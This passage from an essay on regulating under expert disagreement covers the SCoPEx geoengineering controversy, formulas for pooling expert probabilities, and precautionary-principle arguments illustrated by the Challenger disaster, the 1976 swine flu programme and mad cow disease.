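Harvard scientists led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to check some of these assumptions. A balloon would carry instruments and propellers to about 20 kilometres and release up to two kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The material would form a plume about a kilometre long, and the balloon would fly back through it to measure the particles. The team compared the amount released to what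 an airliner emits in about a minute.

In 2019 Harvard appointed an external advisory committee, though no government had required one. Louise Bedsworth, a California state official, chaired it, and its members included specialists in science, law and public policy. The committee was to review the project's safety and legality and decide how the team should consult the public. It could only make recommendations, but the researchers had said they would not go ahead without its approval.

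The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from the Swedish Space Corporation's base near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. This flight would only test the equipment, and the balloon would release nothing. Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee to ask it to stop the project.

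In their letter, they warned that temperatures would rise very fast if the world came to depend on particles in the stratosphere and then stopped adding them, and that the prospect of a technical remedy might weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also objected to who had made the decisions. The researchers had arranged the flight without consulting the Saami or the Swedish public, and the committee reviewing it had no member from Sweden and consisted almost entirely of people from the United States.

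On 31 March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the Swedish public had been properly consulted, including on whether to fly at all. The team agreed, and the Swedish Space Corporation also withdrew. The consultation never took place. Keith moved to the University of Chicago in 2023. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment and that his group expected to use the equipment for other stratospheric research.

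### Physical risk or consent

The committee did not find that the flight was dangerous. The balloon would have carried no particles to release, and scientific balloons have flown from Kiruna for decades. The Saami Council had no study of the particular danger, so its letter would have failed the WTO's test for a divergent opinion if it had been a risk judgment about that flight. But the council was pointing out that nobody had consulted the Saami, which required no such study.

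Physical risk still played some part. People objected to this balloon because they feared what successful research might lead to, and they would hardly have objected to an untried weather balloon. That fear depends on predictions that the experiment would make deployment more likely, that governments would deploy badly or stop suddenly, and that the resulting harm would exceed the harm from the warming that deployment prevented. Atmospheric scientists can say a good deal about how fast temperatures would rebound after a sudden stop, but they have no special knowledge of whether a two-kilogram experiment makes governments more likely to spray millions of tonnes.

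In 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how such particles might brighten clouds. The city halted the work and hired consultants, who found no measurable health risk. Despite this finding, the council voted unanimously to reject the experiment. Members were unhappy that the researchers had not told the city in advance.

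Ten members of the SCoPEx committee later defended this kind of oversight in *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* (Jinnah, Talati et al., 2024). They argued that even an experiment with negligible physical effects can need public scrutiny because of the wider concerns it raises. Many researchers disagree, pointing out that scientists routinely release tracers and particles outdoors without asking a whole country for permission, and that an experiment's purpose does not change what the particles do.

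A consent requirement must also limit whose consent counts. The people near Kiruna had a good claim to be consulted about a launch from their land. They had a weaker claim to decide whether anyone should learn more about stratospheric particles, because the results would matter just as much to farmers in India or Nigeria, whom nobody consulted about starting or stopping the research. No experiment on a global technology can proceed if every affected group has a veto. But if only the launch site's neighbours have one, researchers can look for a more welcoming site, which is roughly what they did when they chose a remote base in another country.

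### Three answers from expert groups

Six days before the Kiruna suspension, the US National Academies published *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), written by a committee chaired by the climate scientist Chris Field. *Reflecting Sunlight* recommended a federal research programme costing $100 million to $200 million over five years, but did not recommend using solar geoengineering. The committee said outdoor experiments should take place only with permits and public engagement, and only if they could supply important observations that models, laboratories and natural events could not. It also wanted "exit ramps", conditions decided in advance under which the programme would end.

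In January 2022 a group of scholars led by Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, published the opposite recommendation in *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement*. They wanted governments to withhold public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, deny patents and never deploy it. Several hundred academics have since signed an open letter supporting them. Biermann's group thought the climate risks were poorly understood, but their main argument was political. They argued that no existing institution could let poorer countries share control of the technology, and they did not believe that governments could build one in time. More than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, responded in 2023 with a letter calling for research to inform any future decision.

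The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors took a middle position in December 2024. It recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming, but would allow research under strict ethical conditions. It also advised the EU to negotiate international rules and oppose deployment for the foreseeable future. Unlike the biodiversity convention's decision, which has no review date, its proposal called for advisers to reassess the evidence every five to ten years.

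None of these groups wanted anyone to start cooling the planet, and none based its advice on an agreed probability of catastrophe. They disagreed mostly about whether research itself is dangerous. The non-use campaign's argument is about international institutions, which are the expertise of political scientists rather than atmospheric chemists. Biermann's critics sometimes dismiss the campaign because many of its signatories are not climate scientists, which is a poor reason to reject an argument of this kind. But the campaign's central claim, that fair control is impossible, is also a forecast, and nobody has a good record of forecasting institutions that do not yet exist. A regulator should probably listen to different experts on different steps of the argument and treat none as an authority on all of it.

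*Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) analyses survey answers from 723 climate negotiators and scientists. Those who expected severe worldwide damage from climate change, and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions, were more opposed to solar geoengineering than more optimistic respondents. A simple comparison of risks would suggest the reverse, because cooling has more benefit when warming is worse. However, respondents who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive of solar geoengineering.

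One explanation is that people who think governments have failed on emissions also expect them to misuse geoengineering. The survey cannot confirm this, because it measured attitudes rather than probabilities and combined scientists with diplomats, whose job is to represent a government. Still, it suggests that an expert's opposition to a technology should not be read as an estimate of its physical danger.

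### Research programmes and state bans

Some governments have begun funding research. In 2020 the US Congress started funding the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to study the stratosphere, partly so that it could detect geoengineering by others. Britain went further in May 2025, when its Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced 21 projects costing about £57 million, including a few small outdoor experiments. One would use a balloon to expose mineral samples to the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing any. The agency promised environmental assessments, consultation with local people and an oversight committee, which all seem to be lessons from SCoPEx.

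In 2024 Tennessee became the first American state to ban geoengineering, prohibiting anyone from releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made violations a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and told its environment department to collect reports of suspected violations from the public.

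Some of the legislators' reasons had a factual basis. The White House had published a report on solar geoengineering research in 2023, at the request of Congress, and Make Sunsets was selling "cooling credits" for balloons it launched in the United States. Other reasons came from the "chemtrails" theory that the white lines behind aircraft are chemicals the government is secretly spraying. The lines are mostly ice, formed when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. Tennessee's bill stated that the federal government might be conducting spraying experiments over the state, and during the debate Senator Frank Niceley cited the criss-cross patterns above his house as evidence. In Florida the sponsor, Senator Ileana Garcia, said that senators regularly received complaints about the trails, though she also presented the bill as a way to separate fact from fiction.

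*Quantifying expert consensus against the existence of a secret, large-scale atmospheric spraying program* (2016), by Shearer, West and colleagues, surveyed 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists. Of these, 76 said they had encountered no evidence of a secret programme. The other mentioned unusually high levels of barium in the air of a remote area. The bisphenol A dissenter had identified a gap in the evidence that colleagues acknowledged, whereas a single odd barium reading could have many sources. It is a reason to take more measurements, but it would not meet the WTO's test for a minority opinion or satisfy the EU court's rule against acting on conjecture.

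State legislators do not have to meet either test. As elected representatives, they may refuse an experiment over their state because residents do not want it, much as Austria may now refuse GM maize without calling it dangerous. A law based on residents' wishes could have named existing companies and research programmes and set out how to ask for permission. Florida's environment department must instead take reports about the sky from people whom the legislature has encouraged to look for a programme that nobody has shown to exist.

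## How combining estimates can hide or magnify a minority

Governments restricted geoengineering without an agreed probability of harm. Officials who do ask experts for probabilities usually get several different ones and must base a single decision on them. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts when data are lacking, and *pooling* means combining those probabilities into one. The pooling formula can determine whether a minority estimate triggers action.

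### Ten experts and three formulas

Suppose a regulator asks ten experts how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster. Eight say 0.1 percent and two say 20 percent.

The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

(8 × 0.1% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 4.08%

The *median* is the middle answer when the regulator lists the answers in order. With an even number of experts, it is the average of the two middle answers. Here both are 0.1 percent, so the median is 0.1 percent.

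For the *geometric mean of odds*, the regulator first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.1 percent becomes odds of 0.001001, and 20 percent becomes 0.25. The regulator multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability:

(0.001001⁸ × 0.25²)^(1/10) = 0.00302, or a probability of about 0.30%

The regulator also needs a rule for when to act. A simple one is to act if

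probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of acting

If a measure would remove half the risk and cost 1 percent of the loss, the threshold for action is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 percent. Only the mean is above it. The table's last column shows how many of the ten experts would have to estimate 20 percent, with the rest at 0.1 percent, for each formula to lead to action.

| Formula | Pooled probability | Act? | Experts needed at 20% |
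|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.08% | Yes | 1 |
| Median | 0.1% | No | 5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.30% | No | 6 |

A regulator who uses the mean would act on a lone dissenter's warning, while one who uses the median would ignore the pessimists until they made up half the panel. The choice of formula therefore determines how much a minority counts, even if the official who makes it considers it a technical detail.

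The formulas also give more weight to different minorities, since the mean is sensitive to alarming answers and the geometric mean to very reassuring ones. If one of the eight optimists changed 0.1 percent to one in a billion, the mean would barely move, from 4.08 to 4.07 percent, but the geometric mean would fall by three-quarters. An answer of exactly zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a convention in which one zero makes the pooled forecast zero under every formula, unless somebody else has said 100 percent.

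Defenders of the geometric mean see this sensitivity as an advantage. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of two experts who estimate 1 percent and 10 percent. If the first changes to 0.1 percent, a tenfold drop, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent. But this is an advantage only if experts can tell such small probabilities apart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* describes a project on human error in which specialists struggled to do so. One who had supplied numbers said, "I had no idea what they actually meant."

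An analyst can reduce the effect of extreme answers by replacing them with less extreme ones before pooling, but Adamczewski warns that the choice of cutoff is subjective and greatly affects the result. In the ten-expert example, raising every answer below 1 percent to 1 percent gives a geometric mean of 1.9 percent, just under the threshold for action. A cutoff of 1.1 percent gives a mean just over 2 percent, which is enough for the regulator to act.

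### When each formula is right

The right formula depends on how the experts' answers relate to one another, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim show in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). The mean is correct when the answers describe alternative possibilities, only one of which is true. Suppose the eight optimists share one theory of the technology and the two pessimists share another. If the pessimists' theory has a 20 percent chance of being right, the probability of disaster is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.1%, which is again 4.08 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also recommends the mean for someone who does not know which of two experts to trust.

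Taking the mean therefore amounts to using the share of experts who hold a theory as the probability that the theory is true. NRC's guidance quotes a 1996 warning against this assumption, since the share depends partly on whom the organisers invited. A regulator can avoid the assumption by judging directly how likely the theory is to be true. In the example, the measure is worth taking if the pessimists' theory has at least a 9.5 percent chance of being right, however many experts believe it.

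All three formulas can understate a danger when experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 1 percent risk, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10 percent. Any average of their answers is 10 percent, but the correct method, which multiplies their odds and divides by the shared starting odds, gives 55 percent. If both had read the same study instead, multiplying would count it twice, and 10 percent would be right. Most members of a regulatory panel have read much of the same literature, so the right figure usually lies between the average and the multiplied result.

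The geometric mean is exact in some more unusual cases, such as when two experts with independent evidence both overstate that evidence to the same degree. For example, each might report odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated what happens when an analyst uses the wrong formula. With two independent sources, averaging produced an accuracy score about a fifth lower than the best achievable. When only one of two alternatives applied, multiplying the odds did worse than always answering 50 percent, while the geometric mean did almost as well as the correct formula.

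Other recent tests, mostly on forecasts by AI models, have not found a formula that always performs best. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that arithmetic pooling tends to preserve disagreement while geometric pooling emphasises consensus. NRC reviews research that found geometric pooling works best when experts are independent and accurate about their own uncertainty, and gets worse as either condition fails.

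These results are of limited help with catastrophes, because researchers can score forecasts only on questions that have since been answered. Tests that use a 50 percent threshold can also make the formulas look interchangeable. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two estimates, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and simple multiplication of odds always fall on the same side of 50 percent. The formulas can disagree at a threshold of 2 percent, and the choice of formula matters most when the estimates are far apart. For the two rival estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic, which differed by a factor of 40 million, the arithmetic mean is half the higher estimate and the geometric mean is about 1/6,000 of it.

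### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who have answered similar questions well. An analyst asks each expert "seed" questions from the field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. The expert answers each with a best estimate and a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

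The analyst then scores each expert on *calibration* and *informativeness*. Calibration is how well the ranges match reality. With 20 seed questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer, so an expert with only 12 such ranges is overconfident. Narrower ranges score higher on informativeness, because an expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can receive no weight.

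This method ignores how many experts hold an opinion. If the two pessimists in the example had the best records and together received 60 percent of the weight, the weighted mean would be about 12 percent, but if they received no weight, it would be 0.1 percent.

Cooke's method can also let very few experts largely determine the combined forecast. Analysts often choose the calibration cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and found that this optimised version put almost all the weight on one or two experts. It did little or no better on 40 new questions than weighting everyone equally, while the version without optimisation reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM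 Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of AI models. The weights gave the best overall balance across the measures, though not the best result on every one, and helped most when unreliable members joined the panel.

The main difficulty is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. In one NRC project, on electrical cables in fires, the organisers had experts practise by predicting results at the 2012 Olympics. Several declined because they thought it irrelevant. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to draw questions from, and experts who are good at predicting next year's laboratory results may be little better than others at judging whether a technology will end in disaster.

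Small probabilities make it harder to tell from outcomes which expert to trust. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unrelated events a 0.1 percent chance and another gives each a 1 percent chance. The chance that none happens is 98 percent if the first expert is right and 82 percent if the second is. If none happens, that is therefore little reason to trust one expert over the other, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

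### "Center, body, and range"

American nuclear regulators have developed a different approach for earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake danger at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then sponsored a committee to recommend how such studies should use experts. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* is a later version of the committee's 1997 guidance.

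A study under these guidelines aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range gives the upper and lower limits. A technical team gathers the available data and models, and scientists who favour rival models defend them at a workshop. The team then weights each model, explains the weights, and builds a combined distribution. A separate review panel follows the whole study and must confirm that the team considered the relevant views.

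Nobody votes, so a model with one supporter can receive substantial weight if it survives the challenges. But the team must exclude any model it finds indefensible. The guidelines rule out keeping such a model at a low weight to appear inclusive, partly because even a low weight can distort the result. In the ten-expert example, giving an indefensible 20 percent estimate a weight of 1 percent would raise the combined probability from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

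The team therefore has much the same power as the officials in Hansson's lake example, who could change the decision by excluding an opinion. The team must at least record its reasons, and the review panel can object. But according to the guidelines themselves, no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the right range. Such a test would make the study unnecessary. Without one, a regulator has to trust the procedure and the people who ran it.

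In newer guidance from 2024, the NRC applies similar principles to other technical questions. It distinguishes the distribution of views in the technical community from a consensus, and warns that experts who adjust their answers until they agree may capture only a narrow part of the truth.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

The EPA kept its experts' answers separate in a 2006 study of fine particles, the airborne specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that engines and power stations produce. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetary benefits in several of the EPA's analyses of air pollution rules, so those totals depended heavily on how deadly the particles are. In 2002 the National Research Council had advised the agency to describe such uncertainties better, by formally questioning experts if necessary.

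Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes how the EPA's consultants did this. They chose 12 experts nominated by other scientists: eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a medical researcher. After a joint workshop, interviewers spent about eight hours with each expert. They discussed the evidence and asked for studies that might support the opposite view, then asked by how much annual adult deaths in the United States would fall if average particle levels fell by one microgram per cubic metre.

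Each expert gave a full distribution. The interviewers preferred to start with the highest and lowest plausible values, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts later met to discuss the anonymous results and could revise their answers privately if they explained why. Four made changes, but only one changed the numbers in his distribution.

The experts' middle estimates ranged from a 0.7 to a 1.6 percent fall in deaths. Ten of the 12 were at least 90 percent confident that the particles cause deaths, while one put the chance at 70 percent and another at 35 percent. Those two gave their middle estimates on the assumption that the particles do cause deaths, so an official who looked only at the middle estimates would miss that one of the 12 thought the effect probably did not exist. In a benefit calculation, an estimated 1 percent fall in deaths with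 a 35 percent chance of being real counts as about 0.35 percent.

The consultants had published a pooled distribution from an earlier pilot with five experts, but decided not to do so this time. The pilot's reviewers had disagreed about pooling, and EPA's science advisers wanted to see each expert's judgment. The consultants had also picked the panel to cover the range of respected opinion, so the number of members holding a view did not show how common it was among scientists. They considered Cooke's method, but doubted they could write seed questions equally suited to epidemiologists and toxicologists.

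Pooling was fairly harmless in the particle study because the experts broadly agreed. When their answers were pooled as a check, no single expert changed the result by more than 8 percent. In the ten-expert example, by contrast, removing one pessimist would cut the mean by 43 percent, from 4.08 to 2.3 percent.

EPA used the elicitation to describe the uncertainty in its benefit estimates, which Industrial Economics says was the elicitation's sole purpose. No expert's answer triggered regulation. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2006 that EPA had used expert elicitation in an earlier draft analysis to estimate ranges of avoided deaths, but considered the estimates too uncertain for the executive summary. Officials who read only the summary would have missed the experts' disagreement.

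The study later also helped address whether the particles are harmless below some level. Only one of the 12 experts had included such a threshold in his answer. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) lists the study alongside scientific assessments and advice from the agency's committees.

### One number or all the answers

An agency must either act or not, and a pooled number makes that decision easier to explain and check. Under the simple rule above, a regulator who has decided how likely each theory is to be right needs only the weighted mean. Averaging is also safer than picking an expert at random. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out that when forecasters are penalized by the square of their error, the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Without a pooled number, an official can choose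 whichever expert supports the decision he or she already prefers.

Pooling estimates keeps a regulator from picking a convenient expert, but the regulator can still pick a convenient formula unless it chooses the formula, the weights and the treatment of estimates of zero before seeing the answers. It should also publish the result under at least one other formula, so that readers can see whether the decision depends on the choice of formula.

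The main argument for reporting every answer is that a pooled number can describe a view nobody holds. None of the ten experts thinks the risk is anywhere near 4.08 percent. One reviewer of the EPA's pilot study objected to pooling for this reason.

The spread also affects what research is worth doing. Suppose the loss would be $100 billion, so the measure costs $1 billion, and the pessimists' theory has a 20 percent chance of being right. If the regulator acts now, the expected cost, including the remaining risk, is $3.04 billion. If a quick study could first show which theory is right, the regulator could skip the measure whenever the optimists were right. The expected cost would then fall to $2.28 billion, so the study would be worth up to $760 million. If all ten experts had said 4.08 percent, the pooled number would be the same, but there would be no rival theories to test.

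A summary of the spread can still hide a minority. Adamczewski recommends showing the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and is much more confident about this than about whether to use the mean or the median. This works well for the widely scattered survey answers he was analysing. In the ten-expert example, however, both ends of that range are 0.1 percent, so it leaves out the pessimists. With a panel this small, the regulator can print all ten answers.

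Reporting every answer requires more work from the experts and the regulator. The experts have to give reasons as well as numbers, and EPA's consultants spent a day interviewing each expert to get both. The regulator then has to say which answers it is acting on. If it restricts the technology to prevent a disaster that eight of the ten consider very unlikely, it is giving the other two at least a 9.5 percent chance of being right, and it should explain why.

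## Should a credible minority be enough? The argument and its objections

The WTO's hormones ruling lets a government act on a warning from a credible minority, but it leaves open whether the government should. The usual argument that it should has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm would be vast or irreversible.
2. Some qualified experts think it has a non-negligible chance of happening.
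3. The regulator has no sound basis for dismissing those experts.
4. A precaution would cost little compared with the harm.
5. The regulator should therefore take the precaution.

As in the ten-expert example, the regulator does not have to agree with the minority. If the minority puts the risk at 20 percent and everyone else puts it at zero, a measure that would halve the risk at a cost of one ten-thousandth of the possible loss is worth taking as long as the minority has more than one chance in a thousand of being right. Few regulators could honestly claim to be 99.9 percent sure that a group of qualified scientists is wrong. This makes the argument strong, but such a low threshold might also let very weak warnings justify action.

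### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a version of this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. With a possible catastrophe, wrongly ignoring the danger is the worse mistake, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the concern.

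His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said afterwards that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

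Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of AI causing human extinction as "fearmongering". Some leading AI researchers thought AI could cause extinction, and Price argues that the journal could not have had enough expertise to rule it out. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.

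Hardly anyone could show that a new technology meets that standard. But Price is asking people to take the risk seriously, which is a smaller demand than asking a regulator to restrict the technology. The *Challenger* example makes these demands look more similar than they are, because the engineers only wanted to wait for warmer weather. Their warning about cold seals would have been a much weaker reason to abandon the shuttle. As Price acknowledges, the engineers had also designed the part they were worried about.

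Von Schomberg is wary of any sliding scale on which worse harms require less evidence. He calls it a normative choice that needs justifying like any other, and doubts that anyone can assign a degree of likelihood to the harms in question. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Price seems right, since a regulator that ignores a warning because nobody can quantify it is in practice treating the probability of harm as zero.

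### Objections to the premises

One objection is that nearly every technology has a qualified critic. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet*, based on a study of 12 children, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine and that large studies found no link, though vaccination rates in Britain fell. A regulator in 1998 might have struggled to rule out Wakefield's warning with 99.9 percent confidence, but it would still have had good reason to keep the vaccine, because withdrawing it would have exposed children to measles. The argument therefore does not oblige regulators to obey every critic, though sometimes the drawbacks of the remedy are the only reason it doesn't.

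Tiny probabilities cause a different problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause some enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely you find the threat, the stranger can keep naming larger harms until the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. Price accepts the objection as reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This answers the mugging case, because the stranger has no expertise. Price adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This helps less, because the probability that experts claim may be large while the chance that they are right is very small, as in the one-in-a-thousand example.

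In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks the premise about cost, arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution, because each carries some risk. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how this can happen. A new strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918 made twelve soldiers ill at a New Jersey base, and one died. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and many of them thought there was little to lose. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was uneasy about injecting 200 million people. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought that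 distributing it after such a sign would take too long. He had some reason to worry, since the 1957 flu epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use.

About 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others. The pandemic never came. The committee and its dissenter were both cautious, but about different dangers.

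Sunstein supports some precautions against catastrophe, so his objection does not defeat the argument. But it means that the regulator must count the harm a precaution may cause as well as its financial cost. If the precaution could itself be catastrophic, Price's reason for putting the burden of proof on one side no longer holds.

### When precaution should apply

Two philosophers have tried to limit the principle to avoid these problems. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapts John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the cautious rule from the lake example. Decision-makers should use it only if they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes they could not accept. The threatened outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes the mugger's threat.

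Many technologies fail the condition about gains, since people care a great deal about the possible benefits of a new vaccine or crop. Gardiner's approach also differs from the five-step argument in how it uses experts. A regulator that trusts the minority's probabilities can weigh expected losses and does not need maximin, while one that distrusts them may use maximin only after deciding by some other means that the danger is realistic.

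Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds two requirements for the remedy. It must be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. It must also be *efficient*, meaning that the regulator should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. Suppose a country stops building nuclear plants because they could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and burns more coal instead. If coal could plausibly cause a catastrophe through climate change, the same version of the principle forbids the switch to coal. The country would have to find another source of energy or use a version that requires stronger evidence. This largely answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, though it may leave few permissible remedies when every alternative is dangerous.

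### Manufactured dissent

People with money can abuse the remaining premise, that the regulator cannot soundly dismiss the experts. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how a small group of prominent American scientists, with support from industry and think tanks, disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists in advance to deny any hazard linked to their products.

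These minorities mostly offered reassurance, so the argument would not have required regulators to act on their views. But interested parties can also pay for warnings. Wakefield had received money from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. A company could likewise fund research into the dangers of a rival's product.

Regulators might therefore want a test for illegitimate dissent. In *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann examine several, including whether dissenters act in bad faith, break scientific standards or refuse to answer criticism. They conclude that none reliably separates harmful from useful dissent. Motives are hard to establish, and the standards are sometimes part of the dispute. A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by checking a dissenter's evidence, as it could with Fouchier's claims about his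 laboratory, but only if someone has already collected that evidence.

Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds, warned correctly that people could catch mad cow disease, but he would have done badly on a test of professional conduct. In May 1990 an MP asked which of Lacey's publications the agriculture ministry had in its library, and the official reply, recorded in Hansard (1990), began with newspaper articles. *Lucy Hodges talks to Richard Lacey* reports that the chairman of the parliamentary committee on agriculture accused him of "losing touch completely with the real world".

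### Mad cow disease

British officials first acknowledged cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. BSE resembled scrapie, a sheep disease with no known danger to people, and spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone emphasise in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that the agriculture ministry had to promote the food industry as well as protect consumers. The ministry kept the disease confidential at first, and most scientists outside the ministry did not hear of it until early 1988.

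The ministry could have kept sick cattle out of the food supply at little cost. Roughly 1,200 cattle had recorded symptoms in 1987 and early 1988, and farmers sent most of them to be sold as food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for destroying those animals would have cost about £1.5 million. Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering nearly the whole national herd, at a cost of £12 billion to £15 billion. In February 1988 officials recommended destroying the sick animals, but the minister, John MacGregor, refused. He wanted to know where the money would come from and feared the policy would harm exports.

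That June the government appointed its first expert committee, under the zoologist Richard Southwood. None of its four members had active research experience with this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. At their first meeting they insisted on removing visibly sick cattle from the food supply. They did not recommend banning the brains of apparently healthy cattle, which might also carry the infection. Southwood later explained that "we felt it was a no-goer" with the ministry, so the advice included a political judgment that the public could not see.

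The government banned brains and certain other offal in November 1989. In the meantime people had eaten an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the disease's incubation period. In May 1990 the government's advisers said nobody could justifiably claim there was no risk to people. Three weeks later the minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

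That assurance made even cheap precautions awkward. Health inspectors proposed that slaughterhouses remove the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. Civil servants persuaded ministers not to require this, because a new rule would revive public debate and lead to demands for more expensive rules. From 1990 scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. In 1995 doctors began to see an unusual form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in young people. In March 1996 the government's advisers concluded that infected food was the most likely cause. By 1998 officials expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis over five years.

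Somogyi (1999), in *Assuring Science Based Decisions*, calls this a tragic case in which the majority accepted a minority's well-founded warning too late. That is true of the public argument, but in private ministry officials had recognised from the start that people might be at risk, and their advisers had refused to rule it out. The official BSE Inquiry (2000) still found that the government had wanted to protect human health and had not favoured farmers over consumers, a conclusion van Zwanenberg and Millstone find hard to reconcile with the evidence. Southwood himself later concluded, in *'Too secret...too late'*, that the ministry had been too optimistic and too lenient with the industry.

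The minority was also badly wrong about the scale. Lacey spoke of a potential 5 million deaths, according to The Independent's *Mad about bad food*, and even a neurologist who broadly supported him thought this an overestimate. The human disease has killed 178 people in Britain, about one for every 28,000 deaths Lacey thought possible. The controls of 1988 and 1989 probably saved some lives, but hardly enough to explain that gap. *Mad-Cow Madness*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, treats the high forecasts as proof of excessive precaution. Their inaccuracy is a good reason not to have slaughtered the whole herd on Lacey's word, but destroying the sick animals was worthwhile even on far lower estimates, including that of the ministry's own officials.

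### Missed warnings and false alarms

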